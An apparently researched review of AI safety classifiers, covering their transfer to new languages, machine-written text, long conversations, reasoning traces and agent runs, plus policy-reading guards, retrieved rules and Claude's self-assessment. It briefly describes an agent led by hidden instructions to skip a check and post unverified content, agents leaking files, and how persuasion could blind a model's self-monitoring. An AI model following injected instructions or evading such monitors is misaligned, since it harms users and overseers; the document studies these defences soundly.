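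In some published results, a classifier's performance in a new language or subject depended partly on the model it was built on. The HerBERT classifier could apply the policy in Polish but failed on the same texts in English, so it needed a base model that handles English. A stronger base model also helped with advanced chemistry. Changing the embedding made by far the largest difference to LionGuard 2's Tamil score, but none of the embeddings that Tan and colleagues tried did well in Tamil. Nobody has yet trained that classifier on Tamil comments written and labelled by native speakers.

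Classifiers did better on Singlish and specialist finance mainly because of new training examples. LionGuard 2's average score was far higher with local comments than with public English texts, and ExpGuard lost nearly all of its lead on prompts without its specialist data. HaloGuard's errors in what are probably Hindi and Thai also seem to come from its training data. Making the model five times larger reduced false alarms by only 8 to 10 percentage points, and the larger model missed more harmful prompts in both languages. Astroware would do better to have native speakers read a few hundred of the harmless translations before it pays for a bigger model.

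## Do classifiers carry over to machine-written text, long conversations and agents?

Classifiers trained on posts, prompts or single answers do not carry over reliably to machine-written text, long conversations or agents. They can miss harm in machine-written text. Widely used guards also miss most unsafe behaviour by agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Training on examples in the new format usually helps, but these examples take much longer to label.

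Early classifiers checked posts that people wrote for other people. A classifier for a chatbot also has to check the model's answers, and in a long conversation the first harmful answer may come after several safe ones. With reasoning models, it also has to check the written intermediate steps, which can contain dangerous details even when the final answer is a refusal. An agent may do harm without writing anything objectionable, for example by emailing a customer file to the wrong person.

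Classifiers used on online posts had problems as soon as they were applied to chatbots. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, reports that models trained on older collections of harmful content did poorly on the chatbot messages in ToxicChat.

### A self-harm detector trained on Reddit

The most detailed case comes from IBM. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a small network on top of a text encoder, trained to detect self-harm. Its data was 40,000 Reddit posts, with a tenth reserved for testing. Posts from a forum about suicide were labelled "self-harm", and posts from a forum for teenagers "safe".

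The team then tested the detector on 20,000 entries from IBM's internal logs, which contain both users' prompts and models' responses. Five people labelled each entry, and the team kept only those on which all five agreed, removing the borderline cases.

| | Reddit posts | Logs, original detector | Logs, after adding log data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.0% | 36.0% | 93.3% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 30.2% | 82.2% |
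| False-positive rate | 1.77% | 0.37% | 0.09% |
| F1 | 0.971 | 0.328 | 0.874 |

The F1 of 0.328 follows from the precision and recall. The published figure, 0.164, is half that and appears to be a mistake.

These rates imply that 89 of the 20,000 entries involved self-harm. The original detector caught 32 of them and raised 74 false alarms. Its false-positive rate was lower on the logs than on Reddit, but its precision fell because self-harm is rare in the logs. With the same recall and false-positive rate as on Reddit, its precision would have been about 20%. Zhang and Ren conclude that false refusals make such detectors almost unusable, but the more serious failure was missing 57 of the 89 self-harm entries.

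### Two hypotheses about the cause

Zhang and Ren hypothesised that machine-written text differs from human text and that people use language models for far more subjects than the Reddit posts cover.

To test the first, they had a paraphrasing model rewrite the Reddit test posts. Recall fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false-positive rate hardly changed. For more than 98% of the rewrites, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the rewrite and the original was above 0.8, which they took as evidence that the meaning was the same.

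That similarity measure can miss important changes in meaning. In one published example, the rewrite left out the writer's statement that he felt alone, yet the similarity was 0.91. In another, the rewrite added a phrase about "just disappearing" to a harmless post about hiding one's age online, and the detector flagged it. Some of the rewrites the detector missed may therefore no longer express a wish to self-harm. The experiment also used an old paraphrasing model, which writes differently from a current chatbot. It shows that rewording can defeat the detector, but it doesn't isolate the effect of machine authorship.

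To test the second hypothesis, the team ran the original detector over the logs and had people check what it flagged. They removed duplicates from the false alarms, checked the rest for variety, and added them to the training data as a third class, "neutral". The new detector caught 83 of the 89 self-harm entries and raised 18 false alarms. A two-class version, which used the log data instead of the teenagers' posts, caught 85 and raised 28 false alarms.

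The added data covered new subjects and included machine-written text, so the improvement supports both hypotheses but doesn't distinguish between them. The large rise in recall is surprising because the new examples were all harmless. One possible reason is that the original detector had learned to separate two styles of Reddit post, and training on the log data made it rely more on the subject. If some test entries were also in the training data, that could explain the drop in false alarms but not the higher recall.

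Collecting false alarms can take a lot of traffic. A set of 40,000 examples split equally into three classes would need about 13,300 neutral ones. At the false-positive rate measured on the logs, finding that many would take roughly 3.6 million log entries.

The improved detector still had low precision and recall for self-harm on ToxicChat and OpenAI's public moderation set. Zhang and Ren attribute this to the benchmarks having few self-harm examples and poor labels. They may be partly right, but the detector was also trained on one company's logs, so it may work less well on other traffic.

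Moving from machine-written training data to human text is difficult too. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025), models trained to rewrite toxic text politely did up to 30% worse when they learned from machine-written insults instead of human ones, because the generators kept using the same few insults. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) similarly describes machine text as compact and human text as widely scattered. A developer who screens both prompts and answers therefore needs examples of human and machine text.

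### When a conversation turns harmful

In October 2026, Liao and colleagues tested ten language models as AI companions. Another model played the user and pressed for a particular kind of harm, such as manipulation. The share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one exchange to 28.1% with seven.

Longer conversations also contain more replies that can go wrong. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being harmful, 51% of seven-exchange conversations would be unsafe, so the increase in unsafe conversations doesn't show that later replies are individually riskier. But a test limited to the first reply would miss 84% of the unsafe seven-exchange conversations, because their first reply was safe.

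Liao and colleagues compared two kinds of label for training their guard. A conversation-level label marks only that something in the conversation was harmful, while a turn-level label marks the reply where the harm began. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "safe" and the 13 categories of harm, was 68.31 with turn-level labels and 67.33 with conversation-level labels.

A difference of 0.98 points means very little. The test has 528 unsafe examples, or about 41 per category, so each category's F1 has a standard error of roughly seven points. Averaging 14 scores reduces that to about two points, which is still twice the difference. The team also trained each version only once, and a different random seed could easily change the result by a point.

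The drop in false alarms discussed earlier is much too large to be chance. But the test favoured turn-level training, because the test examples, like those used for turn-level training, ended at or just before the first harmful reply. The test is still reasonable for a guard that has to decide after each reply whether to step in.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, produced the turn-level labels. It agreed closely with people on whether a conversation was unsafe (Cohen's kappa 0.95 on 390 conversations), but that check did not cover where the harm began. The model had to quote at least one harmful reply, and the team treated the earliest quoted reply as the start of the harm. If the model missed an earlier harmful reply, the guard was trained on that reply with the label "safe".

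Training on these generated conversations helped with real ones. On two collections of conversations from companion app users, the trained classifier's F1 for harmful conversations was 0.420 and 0.593, compared with 0.275 and 0.304 for Llama Guard 3 under the same policy. The higher scores are still poor, since flagging every conversation would give 0.464 on the first collection and 0.877 on the second, where most conversations are harmful.

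### Reasoning that is less safe than the answer

When a user asks a model how to get a banned item past airport security, the model may work through several methods in its reasoning and then refuse to help. If users or other programs can read the reasoning, a classifier that checks only the final answer will miss the harm.

TRACE (Wu et al., August 2026) tested 18 guards on 5,000 examples, each containing a prompt, reasoning and a final answer. The guards averaged an F1 of 0.758 on prompts, 0.705 on final answers and 0.663 on reasoning. The table shows results for some of the guards.

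| Guard | Prompt | Final answer | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard (8 billion) | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| PolyGuard (8 billion) | 0.912 | 0.842 | 0.826 |
| Octopus (14 billion) | 0.826 | 0.825 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 0.884 | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 0.864 | 0.699 | 0.596 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 0.665 | 0.629 | 0.507 |

Part of the gap between prompts and reasoning arises because 57% of the prompts were unsafe, compared with 46% of the reasoning texts. A guard with 75% recall and a 20% false-positive rate on both would have an F1 score of 0.79 on the prompts and 0.76 on the reasoning, which would explain about a third of the average gap. Final answers and reasoning had nearly equal shares of unsafe texts, so the four-point gap between their scores is a fairer measure of how much harder reasoning is to judge.

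The best guards scored only about two points lower on reasoning than on answers, so guards built for ordinary chat can classify reasoning fairly well. WildGuard scored ten points lower. Differences in training data may explain its larger drop, but the guards also differ in base model and policy.

Labelling a model's reasoning also requires a policy decision that wasn't made for older labels. A model may describe a dangerous method to explain why it should refuse. One company may consider that description harmful because somebody could read it, while another may allow it if the reasoning stays hidden. In TRACE, three language models voted on the label. People reviewed only the items for which no model in the majority gave an exact quotation as evidence, so few labels reflect a human decision on this question.

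### Judging what an agent does

An agent's run is the record of its messages, actions and tool results. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 generated runs, 497 of them unsafe. In one run, hidden instructions lead an agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary on the chat service Discord.

The general guards missed most of the unsafe runs. Llama Guard 4 caught 30.9%, Llama Guard 3 caught 3.8%, and Qwen3Guard caught 0.4%. Format is only part of the reason. Each guard also received its usual instructions, which for Qwen3Guard are to check whether the last response contains violence, sexual material or other listed content. An unverified Discord post contains none of these, so "safe" can be the correct label under those instructions.

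AgentDoG, a four-billion-parameter guard model trained on agents' runs, had a recall of 88.9% and an F1 of 0.711. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 0.767. Flagging every run would give an F1 of 0.664 on this test, only 0.047 below AgentDoG and 0.103 below GPT-5.4.

Guards can do better when they judge one action at a time. In *SafePred* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard labelled 89.4% of individual steps correctly, close to the 90.6% of a system designed for agents. But if most steps are safe, a guard can be accurate overall and still miss many of the dangerous ones, and some harm is not visible in a single step. *BraveGuard* (2026) uses labels for whole runs because the safety of an action may depend on which files the agent opened earlier or where it sends data afterwards. For example, reading a file of passwords may be part of a legitimate task, but probably isn't if the agent then uploads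 the file to a stranger's server.

### UniGuard: one case in five formats

Developers could train a separate guard for each format. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, instead tried to teach one small guard that the same danger can appear in several formats. They started from the smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and built the data as follows:

1. They chose 1,000 labelled cases from WildGuard's data, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, including both clear and difficult ones.
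2. They kept the original prompts and, where available, the responses.
3. A language model modified not to refuse turned each case into conversations, runs by one agent and runs by several agents working together. A request for private data, for example, could become a run in which an agent sends out a customer record.
4. The result was 8,482 training items, about 70% of them agents' runs.

Ordinary training would treat these items as unrelated. UniGuard adds a contrastive loss, which rewards the guard for giving similar embeddings to different versions of the same case. For an item with embedding $z_i$ and another version of its case, with the same label and embedding $z_p$, the loss is:

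$$\ell_{ip} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_a \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

The sum covers the other items in the training batch, and $\tau$ is set to 0.07. Suppose the batch has only one other item, from an unrelated case. If the matching version has a similarity of 0.8 and the unrelated item 0.6, the loss is about 0.06. If both have a similarity of 0.7, the loss is about 0.69. Training therefore lowers the loss by pulling matching versions together and pushing the unrelated item away.

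A further term compares the guard's confidence about a prompt in one format with how well it judges the same prompt in the others. For example, the term penalises the guard if it is 95% confident in one format but gives the correct label only a 60% probability in the others. Too much confidence is penalised twice as heavily as too little.

The table shows F1 on three tests. "Ordinary training" means training on the same recast data without the two extra terms.

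| Test | New to the guard | Before training | Ordinary training | UniGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Format of the agent's log | 0.098 | 0.467 | 0.664 |
| PolicyGuardBench | Policy | 0.043 | 0.550 | 0.648 |
| DynaBench | Policy | 0.567 | 0.655 | 0.749 |

UniGuard gained 45 points on average, 32 of them from ordinary training on the recast data. Adding new formats did little damage to its performance on ordinary prompts and responses, where average F1 across eight tests fell by 0.35 points.

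UniGuard's F1 of 66.40% on ATBench is exactly what a guard would get by flagging every run. Versions with four and eight billion parameters scored 67.1% and 66.8%, and versions trained without the prompts, responses or conversations scored 66.0–66.3%. Such similar scores suggest that these guards flagged nearly everything. The original Qwen3Guard flagged almost nothing, so much of the 57-point gain may come from flagging more runs rather than from better distinguishing safe runs from unsafe ones. Precision and recall would show whether it does.

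UniGuard's confidence did carry some information. On the 73% of ATBench runs where it was confident enough to decide without review, F1 was 0.750.

The formats in these tests were also not entirely new to UniGuard, which had trained on thousands of agents' runs. ATBench only recorded such runs differently. Removing the single-agent runs from training lowered F1 on ATBench by four points, but the training data still included multi-agent runs, which a stricter test would also remove. The results support adding examples of each format a product uses, but they don't show that a guard trained only on chat can learn to judge agents.

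### Labelling longer and rarer examples

Reading time alone makes these labels expensive. The table uses average lengths from Pham and colleagues and, in the last row, from Li and colleagues. It assumes that 1,000 tokens contain 750 words and that a labeller reads 250 words a minute and earns $12 an hour.

| Item | Average tokens | Reading time | Cost of three judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 53 | 10 seconds | $0.10 |
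| Response | 130 | 23 seconds | $0.23 |
| Conversation | 275 | 50 seconds | $0.50 |
| Agent's run (UniGuard) | 1,000 | 3 minutes | $1.80 |
| Agent's run (ATBench) | 3,950 | 12 minutes | $7.11 |

At these rates, three judgements on each of 10,000 prompts would cost about $1,000, compared with $71,000 for 10,000 runs like those in ATBench. Labellers who understand code and system logs would also earn more than $12 an hour.

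Labelling where or how a run went wrong takes more work than labelling it safe or unsafe. For ATBench, two reviewers checked every run and a third settled disagreements. They changed only five of the 1,000 safe-or-unsafe labels but corrected details on 129 unsafe runs. In a separate check, three people matched the final label for the type of failure only 67% of the time. The small number of changes to the safe-or-unsafe labels is encouraging, but the reviewers could see the existing labels and may have been inclined to accept them.

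*DreamGuard* (2026) labels the step where harm began using a first guess from GPT-5.1, two independent human reviewers and a further decision if the reviewers disagree. If the record doesn't clearly show which step was the first dangerous one, the run keeps its overall label but is left out of timing tests. This is better than making reviewers guess, because a wrong step label would train a guard to interrupt a harmless action.

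Real records of agents' mistakes are scarce because companies have little reason to publish them and they may contain private data. Training on generated runs can help. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 2,000 generated runs, and its accuracy on R-Judge, a test made from real agents' records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. R-Judge has only 564 cases, but a gain of about 37 correct answers is probably not due to chance.

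Software can also produce some of the labels by recording what an agent does. *MobileGrail* (2026) covers agents that operate phone apps. Its simulated system logs the effect of every action, and a verifier checks whether that effect went beyond what the user authorised. A run counts as unsafe only if an unauthorised effect occurred. Each unsafe run has a harmless counterpart, in which the agent may perform the same operation with the user's permission. Because the label depends on what the user asked for, a guard trained on such pairs can't just learn that transferring money is dangerous.

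## Can a written policy or a few retrieved examples replace retraining?

A strong language model can often apply a new policy from its text alone, and it may do about as well as a trained classifier when it only has to label content safe or unsafe. Sorting unsafe content into fine categories is harder, and the model does this much better with guidance drawn from labelled cases, even if it reads only ten short rules at a time.

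### Why a new rule makes old labels wrong

Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that Anthropic's usage policy now forbids repeated, needless cruelty towards its AI models. If a user spent an hour insulting Claude for no reason, a labeller following the old policy would have marked the conversation "safe" if it broke no other rule, but the same conversation violates the new policy. The rule doesn't cover ordinary frustration, criticism or testing, so a classifier that flagged every rude message would also be wrong. Anthropic says in its *Usage Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on November 12, that it will keep changing the rules as the technology and its risks develop.

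A classifier's overall score can hide its failure to apply a new rule. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labelled conversations are unsafe, and a new rule makes another 100 unsafe. A classifier that reproduces the old labels perfectly catches 1,000 of the 1,100 unsafe conversations and raises no false alarms, so its F1 is 0.95 even though it misses all 100 that the new rule added.

Adding a rule usually requires more relabelling than dropping one. If the company drops its rule on profanity and its labels specify categories, labellers need to reread only the examples marked as profanity. A new rule could apply to any of the 9,000 conversations marked "safe", so someone has to search them all, probably with a language model's help.

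### Models that read the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer's policy and a text as input, reasons about how the rules apply, and gives a verdict. The developer can change a rule by editing the policy. Suleymanov and colleagues give the example of a healthcare startup that wants its chatbot to explain general wellness but not to diagnose or prescribe. A guard fine-tuned to block all medical questions would need new labels and more training, whereas a policy-reading model needs only a new sentence or two in its policy.

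CourtGuard, their own system, works with different language models and adds a debate:

1. Software cuts the policy documents into overlapping passages. It retrieves those whose embeddings are most similar to the embedding of the answer under review.
2. A language model playing the "attacker" argues that the answer breaks these rules or could lead to real harm. Another, the "defender", replies, for example by pointing to an exemption for research. They do this twice.
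3. A "judge" model scores the answer from 1 to 3 for breaking rules and from 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 2 or 3 means "safe", 4 means "borderline", and 5 or 6 means "unsafe".

Retrieval may be a weak point. If the software finds the passage that bans something but misses the exemption two pages later, the debate starts from an incomplete policy.

The table shows average F1 on eight safety tests, with the original labels.

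| System | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.75 |
| WildGuard | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b, simple prompt | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted to reason | 0.82 |
| CourtGuard with gpt-oss-20b | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 70B, simple prompt | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted to reason | 0.84 |
| CourtGuard with Llama 3 70B | 0.84 |

CourtGuard matched or slightly beat WildGuard without any safety training of its own. But the debate and the retrieved policy may have contributed little to this result. Llama 3 scored just as well with a single prompt instructing it to reason, and gpt-oss-20b gained only four points from the full system.

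These tests mostly cover familiar harms, so they provide little evidence about unusual rules. To test an unfamiliar policy, Suleymanov and colleagues gave CourtGuard a set of rules on Wikipedia vandalism. It correctly classified 90% of 100 edits, half of which were vandalism. The result is encouraging, although with so few edits the true accuracy could be between about 83% and 94%. Language models can also recognise vandalism fairly well without being given rules. A harder test would use a rule that contradicts the model's usual judgement.

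When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it cautioned that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still perform better than the model given only a written policy.

### Retrieving lessons from judged cases

A written policy rarely records every decision a moderation team has made about borderline content. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, tested whether a model could use such decisions without retraining. Sun and Zhang, who work for the Chinese company Qiyuan Tech, drew their test from a live safety system that processes about 12 billion tokens a day. Its policy has 16 broad categories, 64 narrower ones and 94 at the finest level.

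One of their examples is the question "Are drugs necessarily a negative thing?" Without guidance, the model classified it as harmless. The company's policy treats it as risky because it is a rhetorical question that casts doubt on the harm of something prohibited, and few people would guess that rule from a category called "drugs".

The system works as follows:

1. An automated pipeline turned about 300,000 labelled examples into more than 105,000 short rules. A typical rule describes when it applies, a common mistake and the correct decision, sometimes with an example.
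2. When a new text arrives, software ranks the rules once by similarity of meaning and once by shared words. It merges the rankings by giving each rule a score of $1/(k+r_1) + 1/(k+r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are its two positions and $k$ is a constant.
3. Another model reorders the best 100 rules and puts the top ten in the prompt.
4. Qwen3-8B reads the category list, the ten rules and the text, and chooses a category.

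The model therefore sees lessons from judged cases, not the cases themselves. Sun and Zhang compared this with random rules from the same collection and with a fixed summary of the 100 rules that the live system retrieved most often:

| Added to the prompt | Exact category correct | Risky texts caught | Safe texts flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% | 95.7% | 6.4% | 0.29 seconds |
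| Random rules | 57.0% | 90.9% | 4.4% | 0.29 seconds |
| Fixed summary | 69.4% | 94.7% | 5.2% | 0.30 seconds |
| Ten retrieved rules | 82.1% | 98.8% | 7.1% | 0.58 seconds |

The first column of results includes safe texts, which have only one correct category, "benign". The test had 934 risky texts and 566 safe ones. The published rates imply that, without any rules, the model recognised 95.7% of the risky texts as risky but put only about 18% in the right category. With retrieved rules, that share rose to about 76%.

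So a general model needed little help to recognise that something was wrong with a text, but a great deal of help to name the violation as the company would. For example, it labelled a slur against Koreans an insult until it was given a retrieved rule that classifies attacks on a protected group as discrimination. Pretraining can teach a model that the phrase is offensive, but not how one company separates two neighbouring categories.

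The labelled cases also improved the yes-or-no verdict. Missed texts fell from about 40 to 11, a bigger improvement than the small rise in recall suggests. False alarms rose from about 36 to 40, which could be due to chance.

The relevance of the rules clearly mattered. Randomly chosen rules raised category accuracy by ten points, possibly because they showed the model how detailed its answer should be, but they also made it miss about 85 risky texts. Accuracy rose from 65.8% with one retrieved rule to 82.1% with ten, then fell to 79.2% with thirty.

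A stronger model still needed company-specific rules. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the exact category 67.6% of the time without rules and 90.4% with them. The small Qwen model with retrieved rules beat Claude without rules by more than 14 points.

This is good evidence that labelled cases can improve a classifier without retraining, but it doesn't show that retrieval is better than retraining, because Sun and Zhang did not fine-tune Qwen3-8B on the same 300,000 examples. Their method also still needs all the original labels. Labelling 300,000 texts once would cost $60,000 at the $0.20 per judgement assumed earlier. Even with the rules, performance on rare categories remained poor. Macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight, rose from 8.1% to only 50.2%.

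Retrieved rules can cause new mistakes when they almost fit a case. One user wrote about being exhausted and crying at a desk without anybody noticing. The model correctly classified this as harmless without retrieved rules, but rules about loneliness could lead it to flag a mental-health risk. A person can read the faulty rule and add an exception, which is much easier than finding the cause of an error in a model's weights.

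After a policy change, somebody would still have to find every affected rule among the 105,000 in the collection, because outdated rules will keep appearing in prompts. Sun and Zhang did not study this upkeep.

Google's system for image ads, described by Qiao and colleagues, reuses past decisions more directly. A large model reviews a small selection of images, and the system copies its verdicts to near-identical images. After a policy change, Google could have the model review the selection again and copy the new verdicts. This works well when advertisers upload many versions of one picture, but it can't help with an ad unlike any in the reviewed set. A model that reads a retrieved rule, by contrast, can apply it to a text with quite different wording.

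### Training a guard for rules it has not seen

Developers can also prepare a guard for later changes by training it to consult whatever rules it receives. Llama Guard's developers did this by deleting categories from the prompt and changing the labels to match. Ghosh and colleagues instead trained a guard on a mix of Aegis 2.0's safety examples and topic-following data, which teaches a chatbot to stick to its assigned task.

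The topic-following set has 1,080 conversations in nine subject areas. Each comes with instructions about what the chatbot may discuss, and in some messages the user tries to lead it off topic. A request for a film recommendation is off-topic for a bank's chatbot but on-topic for a cinema's. The model can't classify such a message from its wording alone, so it has to learn to check the instructions.

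The team then tested the guard on four categories that it added to the policy after training. The table shows F1.

| New category | Safety data only | Safety and topic-following data |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Legal advice | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Medical advice | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Requests for explicit images | 0.699 | 0.772 |

The extra data helped in every category, by four points on average, which is a useful gain from a fairly small dataset with no examples of the new categories. The guard's average score on public safety tests also rose slightly, from 0.808 to 0.816.

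However, the new categories were fairly familiar. Aegis 2.0's policy already had categories for unauthorised advice and sexual content, which probably explains why the guard did reasonably well without the topic-following data. The test prompts were also synthetic. The experiment supports adding this kind of data to a training set, but it is weak evidence that the resulting guard could enforce a rule as unusual as the one about rhetorical questions on drugs.

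### Self-assessment and feedback from deployment

A policy change at least tells a developer what to look for. New kinds of misuse don't, so developers also need a way to find harms for which they have neither a rule nor an example. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states:

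- whether the user may have made a harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence.

This takes little extra compute because the model has just processed the conversation and the results are still in its cache. The server only has to process the extra instruction and generate a few more tokens. A separate guard of the same size would have to process the whole conversation again.

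With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier considered potentially harmful, at a 1% false-positive rate. It flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they are not recall in the usual sense. They don't account for misuse that both models overlook or that only self-assessment catches.

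The results from real use are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers.

A developer can turn such finds into training data like this:

1. Reviewers read the flagged conversations, starting with the most urgent, and judge them under the written policy.
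2. They label confirmed misuse "unsafe" with the right category. False alarms become hard negatives.
3. If a find fits no existing category, the team writes a new rule and searches older traffic for similar conversations.
4. The team retrains the small classifier and tests it on a separate random sample.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves misuse, and self-assessment does catch 78% of it at a 1% false-positive rate. In a million conversations, it would flag 780 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 7% of the flagged conversations would be harmful. If three judgements on a conversation cost $0.50, as the previous section estimated for short ones, each confirmed harmful example would cost about $7. Finding one by reading conversations at random would cost $500.

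The same process can improve the main model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says the company may respond to flagged problems by updating its reward models, which score answers during training, or by changing the instructions it gives its deployed models.

This feedback loop excludes anything that self-assessment misses. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that an attacker who has persuaded the model to help may also have persuaded it that nothing is wrong. The short commentary reports no experiment, but the risk is real because the same weights process the same persuasive text twice. A separate classifier has its own blind spots, but a prompt written to persuade Claude may not affect it. Self-assessment also comes after the reply, so it can't prevent that reply from being harmful. Anthropic uses it as an additional layer of defence,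 which seems the right role.

### The price of avoiding retraining

Methods that avoid retraining usually make every check slower or more expensive. CourtGuard's two rounds of debate and final judgement take five model calls per answer. Five calls for each of a million short comments a day would cost about $5,400 a day at the GPT-5.2 price used earlier. The actual cost would be higher because each call also has to process policy passages and earlier arguments. A small text encoder could check the same comments for less than a dollar a day.

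Retrieved rules need less computation than a debate, but they roughly doubled the response time in Sun and Zhang's system. The fixed summary hardly slowed it down, because every prompt began with the same text and the server could reuse its earlier work. The system handled about 66 requests per second with the summary and 34 with retrieved rules, so a company would need almost twice the hardware for the more accurate version. The summary achieved nearly two-thirds of the improvement in category accuracy. A company that only needs to know whether to block a text might reasonably choose the summary if it can accept the lower recall.

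When Qwen3-8B was given retrieved rules, having it reason before answering raised its accuracy from 82.1% to 85.6% but lengthened each check from 0.58 to 3.9 seconds. That delay is acceptable for reviewing past conversations, but it is long for a chatbot user whose message has to pass the check first.

For a busy service, the best use of a large model that can read a written policy may be to relabel the training set cheaply after the policy changes. The large model then runs once per training example instead of once per message, and a small classifier trained on the new labels checks the messages.

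Even then, the system depends on the large model's judgement. If the model classifies every question about drugs as harmless, a vague rule won't change its verdicts. A new version of the model may also apply the same rule differently, so the developer has to retest the system after a model update even if the policy hasn't changed.

To measure a recall of about 90% to within five percentage points, those tests need around 140 labelled unsafe examples for each new rule, along with labelled safe examples that nearly break it. People should label both kinds without seeing the system's output.
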